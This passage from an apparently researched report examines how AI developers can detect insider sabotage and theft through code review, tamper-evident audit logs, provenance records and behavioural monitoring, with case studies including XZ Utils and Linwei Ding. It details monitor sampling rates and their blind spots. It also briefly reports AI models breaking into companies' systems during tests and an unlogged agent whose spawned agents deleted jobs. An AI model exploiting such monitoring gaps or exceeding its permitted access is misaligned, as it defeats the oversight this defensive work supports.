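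There is little public evidence on whether the remedies worked, and it is mixed. xAI did publish prompts on GitHub, where Newsday found instructions telling Grok to be extremely sceptical and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. In July 2025, however, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. xAI attributed this to an update in code that feeds the bot, which had been live for about 16 hours, and did not describe the update as unauthorised. The new rule against unreviewed edits may therefore have worked as intended, but it could not help with a bad change made by the company itself. The monitoring team did not prevent many hours of offensive posts. Publishing prompts also has a limit, because readers have to trust that the bot is using the text on GitHub.

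### How a contributor gained control of XZ Utils

Both changes to Grok came to light quickly because their effects were public and clumsy. The XZ Utils case shows how a patient person can gain control of the review process itself. XZ Utils is a free set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. For years, a single volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful changes. During 2022, other accounts complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to share control. Investigators suspect these accounts belonged to the same operation. Collin had said openly that he had little time and was struggling with his health. He gradually gave Jia Tan the power to merge changes and, by 2023, to publish releases.

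In February and March 2024, Jia Tan published two releases of XZ Utils containing a backdoor that would have let whoever held the right key take control of affected servers that accept remote logins. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer with no role in the project, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and warned the public on March 29. Several test versions of Linux had already included the backdoor, but the main stable versions had not. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

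The project did not require independent review of a maintainer's own work, so Jia Tan could publish a release that nobody else had examined. Collin's review of Jia Tan's early contributions may have been good, since those contributions were apparently useful. But each one increased Collin's trust in Jia Tan, and he eventually relied on that trust instead of review.

AI developers know who their employees are, so they are less vulnerable to a contributor with a fake identity, but they can still make the same mistake with a respected senior engineer. A senior engineer can reasonably have authority to approve more changes, but someone else should always review the engineer's own changes. Freund's discovery also owed a lot to luck, because he happened to be measuring performance on that machine and might not have noticed a slightly faster backdoor.

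### The work that reviewers seldom see

Review practices developed around code, which only partly determines how a model behaves. The largest gap is in reviewing datasets, because a reviewer can read 50 changed lines of a program but not a million training examples. Sampling helps only if the reviewer knows where to look. Suppose an insider adds 200 harmful examples to a file of a million. A reviewer who reads 500 random examples from the whole file has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing any of the 200. If the software shows only the additions, the reviewer can read all 200 in an afternoon. If the 200 are part of a legitimate delivery of 50,000 new examples, a random sample of 500 from that delivery has about an 87 per cent chance of including at least one.

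These figures assume that the reviewer recognises any harmful example they see, which may be optimistic because poisoned training data can look ordinary. The calculation is still a good reason to treat datasets like code, by storing old versions, listing every change and naming the person responsible for each addition.

A training environment consists of simulated tasks and a program that scores the model's attempts. The scores determine what training rewards. A colleague can check that the scoring program runs without errors without asking what a model would learn from it. Someone also has to read the highest-scoring attempts, which ordinary code review does not require.

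Configuration files hold the settings for a training run, such as which data to use and how fast the model should learn. Changes to them are short, so they look trivial. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs because of a single obscure debugging setting. That accident was obvious, but a setting that made a model slightly worse would attract much less attention.

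One-off experiments often escape review. A researcher writes a script, runs it once and reports the result, and nobody has to approve the script because it never enters the shared code. Yet the result may decide how the company trains its next model. The number of experiments is also growing. OpenAI reported that the number per active experimenter in August 2026 was the highest in data going back to January 2025. Reviewing every experiment would be impractical, but a developer could require a colleague to rerun any experiment that is about to change a major training run, using the original script and data. This would catch a false report of the results, but not an experiment designed to mislead.

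### When AI writes most of the code

Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing states that its AI model Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. The average daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing does not define a contribution or state how much of this code is used without human edits. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Claude also increasingly runs experiments, produces training data, automates evaluations and reviews code.

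People cannot increase their reading at that rate. An engineer who spent one hour a day reviewing colleagues' code in 2024 would need 45 hours a day to read 45 times as much at the same pace. Reviewers therefore have to skim, choose what to read or have a machine do the review.

Peer review has weakened in some respects at open-source AI projects. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, compared code changes at 224 organisations in early 2024 with changes between late 2025 and mid-2026. In both periods, a second person formally reviewed about 80 per cent of changes without detectable AI use. For accounts that use automation to submit very large numbers of changes, the share reviewed fell from about 50 per cent to below 30 per cent. By June 2026, human comments per line had fallen to 46 per cent of their 2024 level on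 changes without detected AI use and to 36 per cent on changes with it.

Over the same period, the typical regular contributor's code output nearly tripled. Together, these figures suggest that people write about as many comments as before but spread them over far more code. Comments on code without detected AI use also fell, which fits better with reviewers running short of attention than with AI-written code needing fewer comments per line.

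Other studies differ on how often people review AI-written changes. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated changes on GitHub received no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing of the rest. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of merged agent-written changes in their sample with no human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 to about 14 per cent by early 2026, which matched the rate for human-written changes.

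Much of that improvement depends on who counts as a reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues found that for 40.1 per cent of agent-written changes, the only person to examine the change was the developer who had told the agent to make it. The equivalent figure for human-written changes was 21.5 per cent. They note that the rate of independent review is higher for agents' work than for human work if that developer counts as a reviewer, and lower if the developer counts as the author. Either choice is defensible for ordinary quality control. For detecting concealed projects, the developer has to count as the author, because the agent did what that person asked. A rule that "a human must review all AI-written code" would let an insider review their own work, so the rule needs to specify that the reviewer is someone other than the developer who instructed the agent.

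AI developers are relaxing human review in some places. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that its automated reviewer would not approve changes, because that was still a human's decision. By July the Claude Code team told Willison that code owners still read every change to the product's core, but that Claude alone reviewed many changes to its outer layers. Over more than six months, the team had dropped human review for particular files once the automated reviewer was catching every issue that people found in them. Whenever a change caused an incident, the team added that change to the reviewer's tests.

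This is a sensible way to build trust in a tool that catches mistakes. It's less reassuring about insiders, because the tests come from problems that somebody discovered, so a concealed change that nobody has noticed never becomes a test. The Claude Code team could add to the test set deliberately harmful changes that colleagues have written to get past the reviewer. Until a company has done that, keeping a human code owner for prompts, training data and scoring programs seems well worth the delay.

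Another response, from Bodkin and colleagues, is to test whether people understand the work they are responsible for. In a comprehension audit, independent experts choose a piece of work and question the people responsible at short notice, without letting them use AI to answer. The work might be a training recipe, a new dataset or a finished experiment, so audits can cover some work that code review misses. If nobody can explain an important part, the company must pause any release that depends on it. No AI developer has yet tried the scheme.

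The proposal is designed to detect widespread loss of understanding and is less suited to catching one dishonest person. If a quarter of all projects would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If a single project in 1,000 is concealed, the same 17 audits have a 1.7 per cent chance of even selecting it. An insider who understands their own work perfectly may also pass. But they would have to justify each design choice to an expert who can ask follow-up questions, which is a harder test of a cover story than a written description. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that covert research could escape these audits entirely, although they expect a developer to notice any project that uses a lot of computing power.

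## Audit logs that one person cannot rewrite

A manager can notice an unexplained use of computing power only if the developer records who used its chips and why. These records belong in an audit log, which shows who did what and when. Investigators may be able to reconstruct a concealed project from the log, but an insider with administrator powers might edit it, so the developer also needs a way for other people to detect edits.

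### What a developer would need to record

Suppose that in March an employee adds 200 examples to a model's post-training data, and in June the deployed model starts giving strange advice about one company. Investigators have to work backwards, finding out which copy of the weights is deployed, which training run produced it, which version of the dataset that run used, and who added the examples. If the record of any step is missing, they can't trace the problem any further back.

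To answer such questions, a developer would need to record at least:

- Access to weights and data, including the account, the device, the file, the amount copied and the approved request behind it.
- Changes to code, settings, datasets and system prompts, with the old and new versions and the names of the author and reviewer.
- Training runs and other large jobs, including who started them, for which project, with what data and settings, and how much computing time they used.
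- Prompts to internal models, with the replies.

Prompts become more important as AI does more of the work, because an employee's instructions to a model may be the clearest evidence of what the employee wanted. The complaint in the OpenAI recorder case relies partly on questions that the engineer allegedly typed into a workplace tool.

Banerjee and Aarne also want developers to record where and when they collected each piece of web data, which model wrote each piece of synthetic data, and every filter staff applied. For each release, they want a record of who approved it, what tests took place and how the model is meant to behave. Without a record of the intended behaviour, an investigator cannot tell whether odd conduct was unauthorised.

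The system that performs an action should write the log entry itself and immediately send it to machines that the person taking the action does not control. The developer also has to keep entries long enough for investigators to use them. If it deletes access records after 90 days, investigators who start at the end of June will have none from March.

### Linking each entry to the one before

An administrator can open an ordinary log file and change a line. Write-once storage, which Banerjee and Aarne suggest for training data, makes this harder, although whoever manages the hardware may still be able to replace it. Somebody may still alter a tamper-evident log, but other people can detect the change.

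The basic tool is a hash function, which turns any file into a short, fixed-length checksum called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 function produces a 32-byte hash. Even a tiny edit to the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

In a hash chain, software calculates each new hash from the new entry and the previous hash together:

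- h₁ = H(entry 1)
- h₂ = H(h₁, entry 2)
- h₃ = H(h₂, entry 3)

A toy calculation shows the effect. Suppose that three entries record engineers copying 12, 7 and 40 files. Instead of a real hash function, use this rule: multiply the previous result by 31, add the new number and keep the last three digits. Starting from zero, the results are 12, 379 and 789. If an administrator later changes the 7 to a 1, they become 12, 373 and 603. Anyone who wrote down 789 can see that something in the history has changed. (The toy rule is easy to cheat, whereas SHA-256 is not.)

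Hash chains are slow to check. To confirm that entry 5 belongs to a chain of a million entries, an auditor who holds only the final hash has to recalculate nearly the whole chain.

### Checking one entry with a Merkle tree

A Merkle tree solves this problem by combining hashes in pairs. For a log with eight entries, H1 to H8 are the hashes of the entries. A is the hash of H1 and H2, B of H3 and H4, C of H5 and H6, and D of H7 and H8. E is the hash of A and B, F of C and D, and the root, R, of E and F.

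```
                 R
         E               F
     A       B       C       D
   H1 H2   H3 H4   H5 H6   H7 H8
```

Suppose that entry 5 records Alice copying a file of weights. An auditor who already holds R wants to confirm that the entry is in the log. The log's operator supplies the entry and three hashes: H6, D and E. The auditor then does the following:

1. Hash entry 5 to get H5.
2. Combine H5 with H6 to get C.
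3. Combine C with D to get F.
4. Combine E with F, and compare the result with R.

If an administrator has replaced Alice's name with Bob's, the first step gives a different H5, the error carries through to the top, and the result does not match R.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Eight entries need three hashes because 2³ = 8, and a million need about 20, or 640 bytes, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach compared their tree with a hash chain in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), using a log of 80 million events. Proving that a randomly chosen event was in the log might take 800 megabytes of data with the chain, but took about 3 kilobytes with the tree.

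Crosby and Wallach also wanted auditors to be able to check that a log had only grown since their last visit. In the eight-entry tree, E was the root when the log had four entries. An auditor who kept E now needs only F from the operator. If E and F combine to give R, the first four entries are unchanged.

### Why somebody else must hold the root

These checks are useless if the administrators hold the only copy of R. They could rewrite entry 5, recalculate H5, C, F and R, and present an internally consistent log. Even recalculating a hash chain of a million entries would take only seconds. Someone the administrators do not control therefore has to hold a copy of the latest root.

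In 1995 Surety, a company that certified the dates of electronic documents, began printing a hash of its records in the *New York Times* every week. Surety could not have rewritten those records unnoticed without altering every library's copy of the newspaper. An AI developer could send the root hash of its log to an outside auditor every hour. The auditor would learn nothing about the research, because nobody can work backwards from the hash to the log entries.

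If roots are sent to outside auditors hourly, administrators have up to an hour to change a new entry before the root covering it is sent. They could also keep two versions of the log and show different roots to different auditors, so the auditors need to compare the roots they receive.

Certificate Transparency applies the same method to the certificates that browsers use to check that a website is genuine. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates, created false ones for Google and other sites. Google engineers then designed public logs, built as Merkle trees, in which anyone can look for certificates issued in their name. Since 2018 Google's Chrome browser has required new certificates to come with evidence that a log has accepted them.

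Someone still has to check the logs. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian company, Fina, issued 12 certificates for an internet address belonging to the network company Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025. It admitted that its monitoring had failed to raise an alarm about this kind of certificate, and that it had not filtered its alerts well enough to make them useful.

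### Records that connect data, code and weights

A log of separate events does not necessarily show which dataset went into which model. Provenance, a verifiable record of the data, code and steps behind a model, supplies this information. At each stage, a system or person signs a statement containing hashes of the inputs and outputs. The digital signature lets others check who signed the statement and whether it has changed since.

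| Signed record | Signer | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Data-processing system | Hashes of the sources, filters and finished dataset |
| Training | Training system | Hashes of the dataset, code, settings and resulting weights |
| Evaluation | Testing system | Hash of the weights, the tests and the raw results |
| Release | The people who approve it | Hashes of the weights and system prompt |

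Suppose a manager reports that a model passed a safety test. An auditor can compare the hash of the weights in the evaluation record with the hash in the release record. If they differ, the company tested one model and released another. Somebody then has to explain the difference, which may have an innocent cause, such as a late bug fix.

The best-known framework for such records in ordinary software is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which Google proposed in 2021 and an industry foundation now maintains. At level 1, a package comes with a record of how it was built. At level 2, the build service signs that record. At level 3, the service keeps the signing key away from the people who run builds. This level matters most against insiders, because an engineer who can reach the key can sign a false record. Version 1.2, published in November 2025, added levels for source code,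 the highest of which requires review by a second person.

Signed build records would have made the XZ Utils backdoor harder to hide. Jia Tan's release archives contained a file that was missing from the project's public source code. If users had accepted only archives that a build service had built from the public source, Jia Tan would have had to add the file there, where anyone could read it.

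Adoption for AI models is at an earlier stage. In April 2025, the foundation that maintains SLSA released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool, which hashes every file in a model and signs the list of hashes. Nvidia began signing the models in its catalogue that year, so customers can check that nobody has altered the files since they were signed. The signature covers only the finished files, so it cannot reveal what somebody planted during training.

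Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes a related concern, that sophisticated attackers might modify a model after training to sabotage it or make it serve their goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) reported in October that the company had built a prototype, running on its production systems, that checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. During that work, Anthropic began signing all text that passes between its models and internal systems, and found one rare, harmless fault. The prototype could expose a swapped model, but not one that an insider had corrupted before its weights were approved.

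Training is the hardest stage to document. The weights change at every step, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with. Banerjee and Aarne consider saving the weights, data and settings at each step, but expect storage to become a major obstacle. If a model's weights take up two terabytes, saving them at each of 100,000 steps would need 200 petabytes. Saving them every thousandth step would need only 200 terabytes. Auditors could then rerun training between two saved copies and check that they get the same result, but training runs do not normally repeat exactly. Banerjee and Aarne call for more research on making them repeatable.

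### The ByteDance intern

Sabotage of training is a good test of logs because it can look like an ordinary fault. According to a ByteDance report of 5 November 2024, an intern tampered with code to disrupt model training in June and July of that year (summarised in Xu, 2024, *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern Accused of AI Model Training*). His reported motive was frustration over how the company allocated resources. ByteDance dismissed him in August and informed his university and two industry anti-fraud groups.

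The public heard about it in October, when much larger claims spread on Chinese social media. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, distinguishes these claims from the company's statement. The posts put the damage at up to $10 million and alleged that the intern had attended meetings about the problem while pretending to know nothing. ByteDance confirmed that he had maliciously interfered with training, but called reports of losses in the tens of millions of dollars and 8,000 affected chips "seriously exaggerated". It said its commercial projects, online business and large models were unaffected.

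ByteDance then sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, plus 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. A Beijing court accepted the case on 25 November 2024, which does not mean it found the allegations true. Mo and Goh of Reuters trace the allegation of deliberate sabotage to an internal ByteDance memo that a state-owned newspaper had cited. The detailed account of what he did therefore comes from his employer, which was suing him, and from social media.

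Rogelberg, Xu, and Mo and Goh do not explain how ByteDance traced the disruption to the intern, so the case is not evidence that audit logs caught him. Logs could have helped by showing who changed the shared code before each failure. Suppose that 200 people can change the code, and that each innocent person has a 20 per cent chance of having done so shortly before any given failure. After five failures, the expected number of innocent people who changed the code before all five is 199 × 0.2⁵, or about 0.06. In practice the list would be longer, because some engineers change the code every day, but investigators would still have a few names to look into instead of 200.

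### Anthropic's contractors and the systems nobody watched

The contractors who used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work had found a flaw in a platform for collecting training data. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary on the company's account, explains that the flaw gave them a key to the models through a vendor's environment, not the service ordinary customers use. The key also worked for Mythos Preview for about two weeks. The contractors did not access model weights or customer data.

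Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip. It had records, because it went through the logs afterwards to assess the harm (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). But nobody was checking what the contractors were doing against what Anthropic had hired them to do.

The same platforms had a larger gap. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on them from May 2025 to April 2026, although about 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the filters and the logging of anything they would have flagged. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report missed the problem because, in the company's words, it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

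Anthropic had kept the raw conversations, so it could use a model to search every message that people had sent. The model marked 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the others came from authorised safety testing. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Developers can learn from this that a setting that turns off a safeguard should never also turn off the record that the safeguard is off.

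Systems that nobody has thought to log are harder to find. A developer could start with records kept for other reasons, such as cloud bills, vendor contracts and the register of access keys. Any system in those records that sends no entries to the central log needs an explanation.

In another incident, according to ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee whose AI use was not logged gave an AI agent an open-ended task on computers that held very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, and colleagues found out when one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but without logs, it cannot confirm this. Investigators would have had the same difficulty if a person had caused the damage deliberately.

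### Reading the log, and reading it correctly

In 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 stored sessions from cybersecurity tests and found that its models had broken into three companies' systems. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reports that the company began the review only after a similar incident involving OpenAI's models. The review missed a set of sessions that the company found in August, which included a fourth break-in, dating from January. These cases involve AI models, but the same delay would have protected an employee from detection.

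Developers cannot read every log entry, so they take samples. An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company monitors internal use of its models. According to a summary by ai.rud.is, one monitor examines 25 per cent of the potentially consequential actions that common coding tools take, but only 0.2 per cent of other internal traffic that involves tools. Staff then read about 50 cases a week. A short project could easily go unread, because a random sample of 0.2 per cent has only an 18 per cent chance of including at least one of 100 suspicious requests. For 1,000 requests, the chance rises to 86 per cent.

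Anthropic plans to bring together records of all its critical development work by January 2027 and use AI to search them for concerning behaviour by people and AI systems. How well such a search can pick out the rare insider who is hiding a project depends on how many innocent people it also flags.

Even a complete log that somebody reads has limits. It identifies a user account, but a colleague may have borrowed that account or an intruder may have stolen it. It also doesn't record why someone made a change, so investigators still have to ask the person behind a suspicious change to explain it. They learn more if they ask before showing that person the log. Someone who made an honest mistake will probably give an explanation that fits the other entries, or admit to not remembering. A detailed story that the entries contradict is much stronger evidence of concealment than the change itself.

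## Monitoring staff behaviour when insiders are rare

Behavioural monitoring helps investigators notice log entries that they may want someone to explain. Software compares each employee's activity with what is normal for that person and job, and refers the biggest differences to security staff. But very few employees have a concealed project, so even if the detector is accurate, most of the people it flags will be innocent.

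### From a log entry to a suspicion

The software first estimates a baseline, or normal level of activity, for each person or role. Suppose Dana, a researcher, has opened an average of 40 files a day over the past six months, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much her daily count varies) of 15. On Tuesday she opens 100. The software divides the difference from her average by the standard deviation, which gives a score of (100 − 40) / 15 = 4.

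The company also has to choose a threshold. If it investigates every score above 3, Dana's activity on Tuesday will trigger an alert. A threshold of 5 would avoid that alert but miss more insiders. No threshold prevents both false alarms and missed insiders, because an innocent person can score higher on an unusual day than an insider does on an ordinary one.

An analyst then looks for an explanation. Dana may have joined a new project or taken over a sick colleague's work. If the records don't settle the question, the analyst can ask her manager and then Dana herself.

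A baseline for the whole team can prevent some of these alerts. If everyone on Dana's team opened about 100 files on Tuesday because a model was due for release, she would not stand out. Team baselines can also expose someone who has behaved oddly since their first week, which would look normal against a personal baseline. Personal baselines work better for jobs that only one person does. Real systems combine many measures, such as login locations, upload destinations and failed attempts to open restricted files.

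### Why most suspects are innocent

A hypothetical developer has 5,000 staff, 5 of whom have a concealed project. Its annual check catches 90 per cent of people with such projects and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. On average, the check flags 4.5 guilty people (5 × 0.9) and about 50 innocent people (4,995 × 0.01). Only about 8 per cent of the people flagged are guilty, so a company that dismissed them all would mostly be dismissing innocent people.

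The result depends heavily on the share of staff who have a concealed project (the base rate), which nobody knows. About 2 per cent of suspects would be guilty if there were one insider among the 5,000 staff, and 48 per cent if there were 50.

A second check can shorten the list. Suppose it catches 80 per cent of the insiders on the list and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the innocent people. That leaves 3.6 insiders and 2.5 innocent people on average, so about 59 per cent of the remaining suspects are insiders. But the two checks together catch only 72 per cent of insiders (0.9 × 0.8), and the expected number who escape rises from 0.5 to 1.4.

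This improvement requires the two checks to be independent, which is hard to arrange. If both use the same logs, an employee with an unusual job will look unusual in both. If half of the innocent suspects also failed the second check, only about 13 per cent of those remaining would be guilty. The second check works better if it uses a different kind of evidence, such as whether anyone approved the work that the logs describe.

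Running a check more often also increases the number of innocent staff it flags. A detector that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of staff every day would produce 50 false alerts a day. If its errors on different days were independent, it would flag 92 per cent of innocent staff at least once in 250 working days. To flag only 1 per cent of them in a year, a daily detector could make only about one mistake in every 25,000 days of individual work.

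An 8 per cent probability is far too low to justify an accusation, but it is enough to justify looking up a suspect's work tickets. It is about 80 times the original 0.1 per cent, and an analyst who spent an hour on each of the 54 suspects could finish within two weeks.

Decoys avoid much of this problem. In October 2024 Anthropic said that it planned to install some, including fake model weights. An employee has no work reason to open a decoy, so the software needs no baseline of normal behaviour and should produce few false alerts. But decoys can only detect people who look outside their own work, and an insider who steals files from their own project may never open one.

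### Detectors tested on an imaginary company

Companies rarely publish records of real insiders, so researchers usually test detectors on synthetic data from the CERT Division of Carnegie Mellon University. Software generated the logins, emails, web visits and file copies of an imaginary company's staff, and the designers added insiders who follow written scenarios.

Duc Le, Nur Zincir-Heywood and Malcolm Heywood reported in 2020 that their system caught up to 85 per cent of the insiders in such data, with a false-positive rate of 0.78 per cent. If it were run once a year on the 5,000 staff in the earlier example and worked equally well, it would flag about 43 people, of whom four would be guilty.

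In 2017, Aaron Tuor and colleagues ranked each employee's activity on each day by how unusual it was. Insiders' harmful days ranked, on average, above about 95.5 per cent of all days. Among 5,000 staff, an average of more than 200 people a day would rank at least that high.

Some versions of the CERT data also contain far too many insiders. Version 4.2 has 70 among 1,000 staff. The imaginary check that catches 90 per cent of insiders and wrongly flags 1 per cent of others would flag 72 people there, 87 per cent of them insiders, compared with 8 per cent at the developer. Version 6.2 is more realistic, with 5 insiders among 4,000 staff, but five are too few to measure a detection rate well, because missing one lowers the rate from 100 to 80 per cent.

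The imaginary employees do not do AI research either. At a real developer, a sudden jump in someone's computing use may just mean that an experiment has worked.

### The polygraph calculation

The US National Research Council did the same arithmetic in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review for the Department of Energy, which was using polygraphs to test staff at its nuclear laboratories. A polygraph records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions. The council considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, and assumed the test was slightly more accurate than typical studies had found.

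| Threshold | Spies who fail | Innocent people who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| Set to spare most innocent people | 2 | 39 | 8 |

If the threshold is set to catch most spies, about 1 in 200 people who fail the test is a spy. A threshold that fails fewer innocent people raises this to about 1 in 20, but then eight of the ten spies pass. The council concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on when screening staff.

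It accepted that the polygraph test might still deter people or prompt confessions, since both depend on what staff believe about the test. The same may be true of monitoring. A false pass can also do harm by reassuring investigators. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while selling secrets to Moscow.

Since 1988, US law has barred most private employers from screening staff with polygraphs, so American AI developers generally could not use them. But the council's arithmetic applies to any test for a rare trait, including software that scores behaviour.

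### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on software for its AI data centres. According to the original indictment, the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), he began uploading confidential files to a personal account on 21 May 2022 and continued until 2 May 2023. Around June 2022, the head of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, offered him a job as chief technology officer. Ding was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023 and met investors for Rongshu there. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan. He did not tell Google about either role. The department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National* later put the number of uploaded files at more than 1,000.

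Google came close to catching Ding in December 2023. Its security staff noticed that he had sent 66 files to a personal account, and an investigator questioned him by video on 8 December. He denied having another job or planning to leave, and signed a statement saying he had deleted any confidential files. The investigator then closed the case, according to The Wire China, a news magazine that covered the trial.

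Ding was in China during that call. Google's entry records showed him at his office in California the same day, because an intern had scanned Ding's badge at Ding's request. Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* (2024) quotes the indictment as dating the scans to 4, 6 and 8 December.

He resigned on 26 December. Around 29 December, Google learned from an outside source that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor event in Beijing the month before. Its investigators searched his full upload history and watched the entrance camera footage only after learning this. He already had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January, and the FBI searched his home the day before the flight.

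In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. The defence had argued that the files were personal notes, and prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the alleged secrets to anyone. On 20 August the trial judge overturned the espionage counts, which required proof that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge found too little evidence of this but upheld the trade-secret counts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that the judge also saw no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were connected to the government.

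On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports. He must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Mint. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

### Which records would have exposed Ding earlier

Google staff testified that software tracking uploads and downloads recorded six million events a day. At that rate, it would have recorded about two billion events over the period of Ding's main uploads. His thousand or so files would have made up roughly one in two million of those events, too few for anyone to find by reading through the log.

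The Wire China reports that Ding uploaded 129 files on the first day and nearly 600 by the third month. Google's monitoring tool relied on identifying details that his files lacked. Counting the files each person sent to personal accounts would have been far more revealing, because it would not have needed those details. It might have led someone to question Ding's uploads in the summer of 2022.

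By 8 December 2023, the investigator had a suspect, a personal account and 66 files, so the base-rate problem had mostly gone away. The easiest check that Google missed was a search for earlier uploads by the same person. It would probably have found the other files, because Google still had the records three weeks later. A routine review of the 90 days before his resignation would have found only the December files, since the main series of uploads had ended nearly eight months earlier.

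According to the US Department of Justice, Google already had a database that combined badge scans, internet addresses and login records, and an alert for employees whose badge and network connection were in different places. Yet Google missed the mismatch in Ding's case, either because the alert did not work or because nobody acted on it in time. Combining the records is therefore not enough, and the person conducting an interview also needs to see the result.

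The intern's testimony suggests one reason why badge records may have been unreliable. She said it was not uncommon for colleagues to scan each other's badges after Google began requiring staff to return to the office in 2023. The requirement gave otherwise innocent staff a motive to falsify a security record. If many mismatches come from staff avoiding an attendance rule, analysts have good reason to stop taking mismatches seriously.

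Some of the evidence was outside Google. When Ding applied to a Chinese start-up programme in 2023, he named a Google vice-president as a reference. Prosecutors said that Ding had created the email address he gave for the vice-president, and that the vice-president had never met him. If the programme had contacted the vice-president through Google's switchboard, Google might have heard of Zhisuan about four months earlier.

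Hindsight makes all of this look easier than it was. A company that does not know which records to compare might try many combinations, and each adds false positives. Twenty independent comparisons that each wrongly flag 1 per cent of staff would together flag about 18 per cent, or 900 people at a company of 5,000. The uploads are the best place to start because they concern the harm itself. On the judge's account of the evidence, Ding was not knowingly working for a government when he took the files, so a search for foreign agents would have had the wrong target. A search for people who hope to start a company would flag a large share of Silicon Valley's workers.

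Google's monitoring seems to have worked better in another case. California Insider's *Ex-Google Engineers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets to Send to Iran* reports that Google's security system allegedly detected the activity of an engineer, Samaneh Ghandali, and that the company revoked her access in August 2023. According to the US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*, prosecutors accuse her and two other engineers of conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other companies. The charges are unproven. She also signed a statement that she had not shared confidential information. Such statements may be useful in court later, but they don't distinguish honest employees from dishonest ones, since both will sign them.

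### The recorder at OpenAI

Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports that a team that looks for surveillance equipment found the recorder in OpenAI's conference room during a sweep on 30 September 2026. Anthropic included similar sweeps in its 2024 security plans. Sweeps are well suited to finding insiders when they are rare, because a hidden recorder is much stronger evidence of wrongdoing than an unusual login.

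An OpenAI conference room had no camera when someone installed a listening device there, so the company added one. In early October, the camera allegedly filmed Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer, checking behind the television. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that staff also found a similar device in a bag he had left in another room, with his wallet and identification. OpenAI reduced his access in stages and coordinated the timing of his dismissal with the FBI, which arrested him on 9 October.

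OpenAI said that its models helped investigators analyse copies of the recorder's data, and that it used them to work out where the device had come from and who had planted it. In Cybernews' *OpenAI claims its AI busted a spying employee*, Adam Pilton, an outside security adviser, said that people probably did the key investigative work and the models supported them. OpenAI has not published enough detail to show whether he is right. The camera footage and the bag would be strong evidence without any AI. By OpenAI's account, its models contributed only after the sweep, when investigators had a particular object to trace.

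Monitoring might have prompted questions about Alfozan earlier. Kikar HaShabbat's *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב*, an Israeli report on the complaint, dates his alleged questions to a workplace tool about meeting rooms to between 17 August and 16 September. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, relaying the Financial Times, reports that he repeatedly asked about OpenAI's meetings with a Saudi ministry and a Saudi state-backed AI company. His interest may have been innocent, since he was well known among people who connect Silicon Valley with Saudi Arabia. The camera footage of him near the executive room might have made the questions look more suspicious, but different teams often hold camera footage and workplace-tool records, and they may compare them only after an incident.

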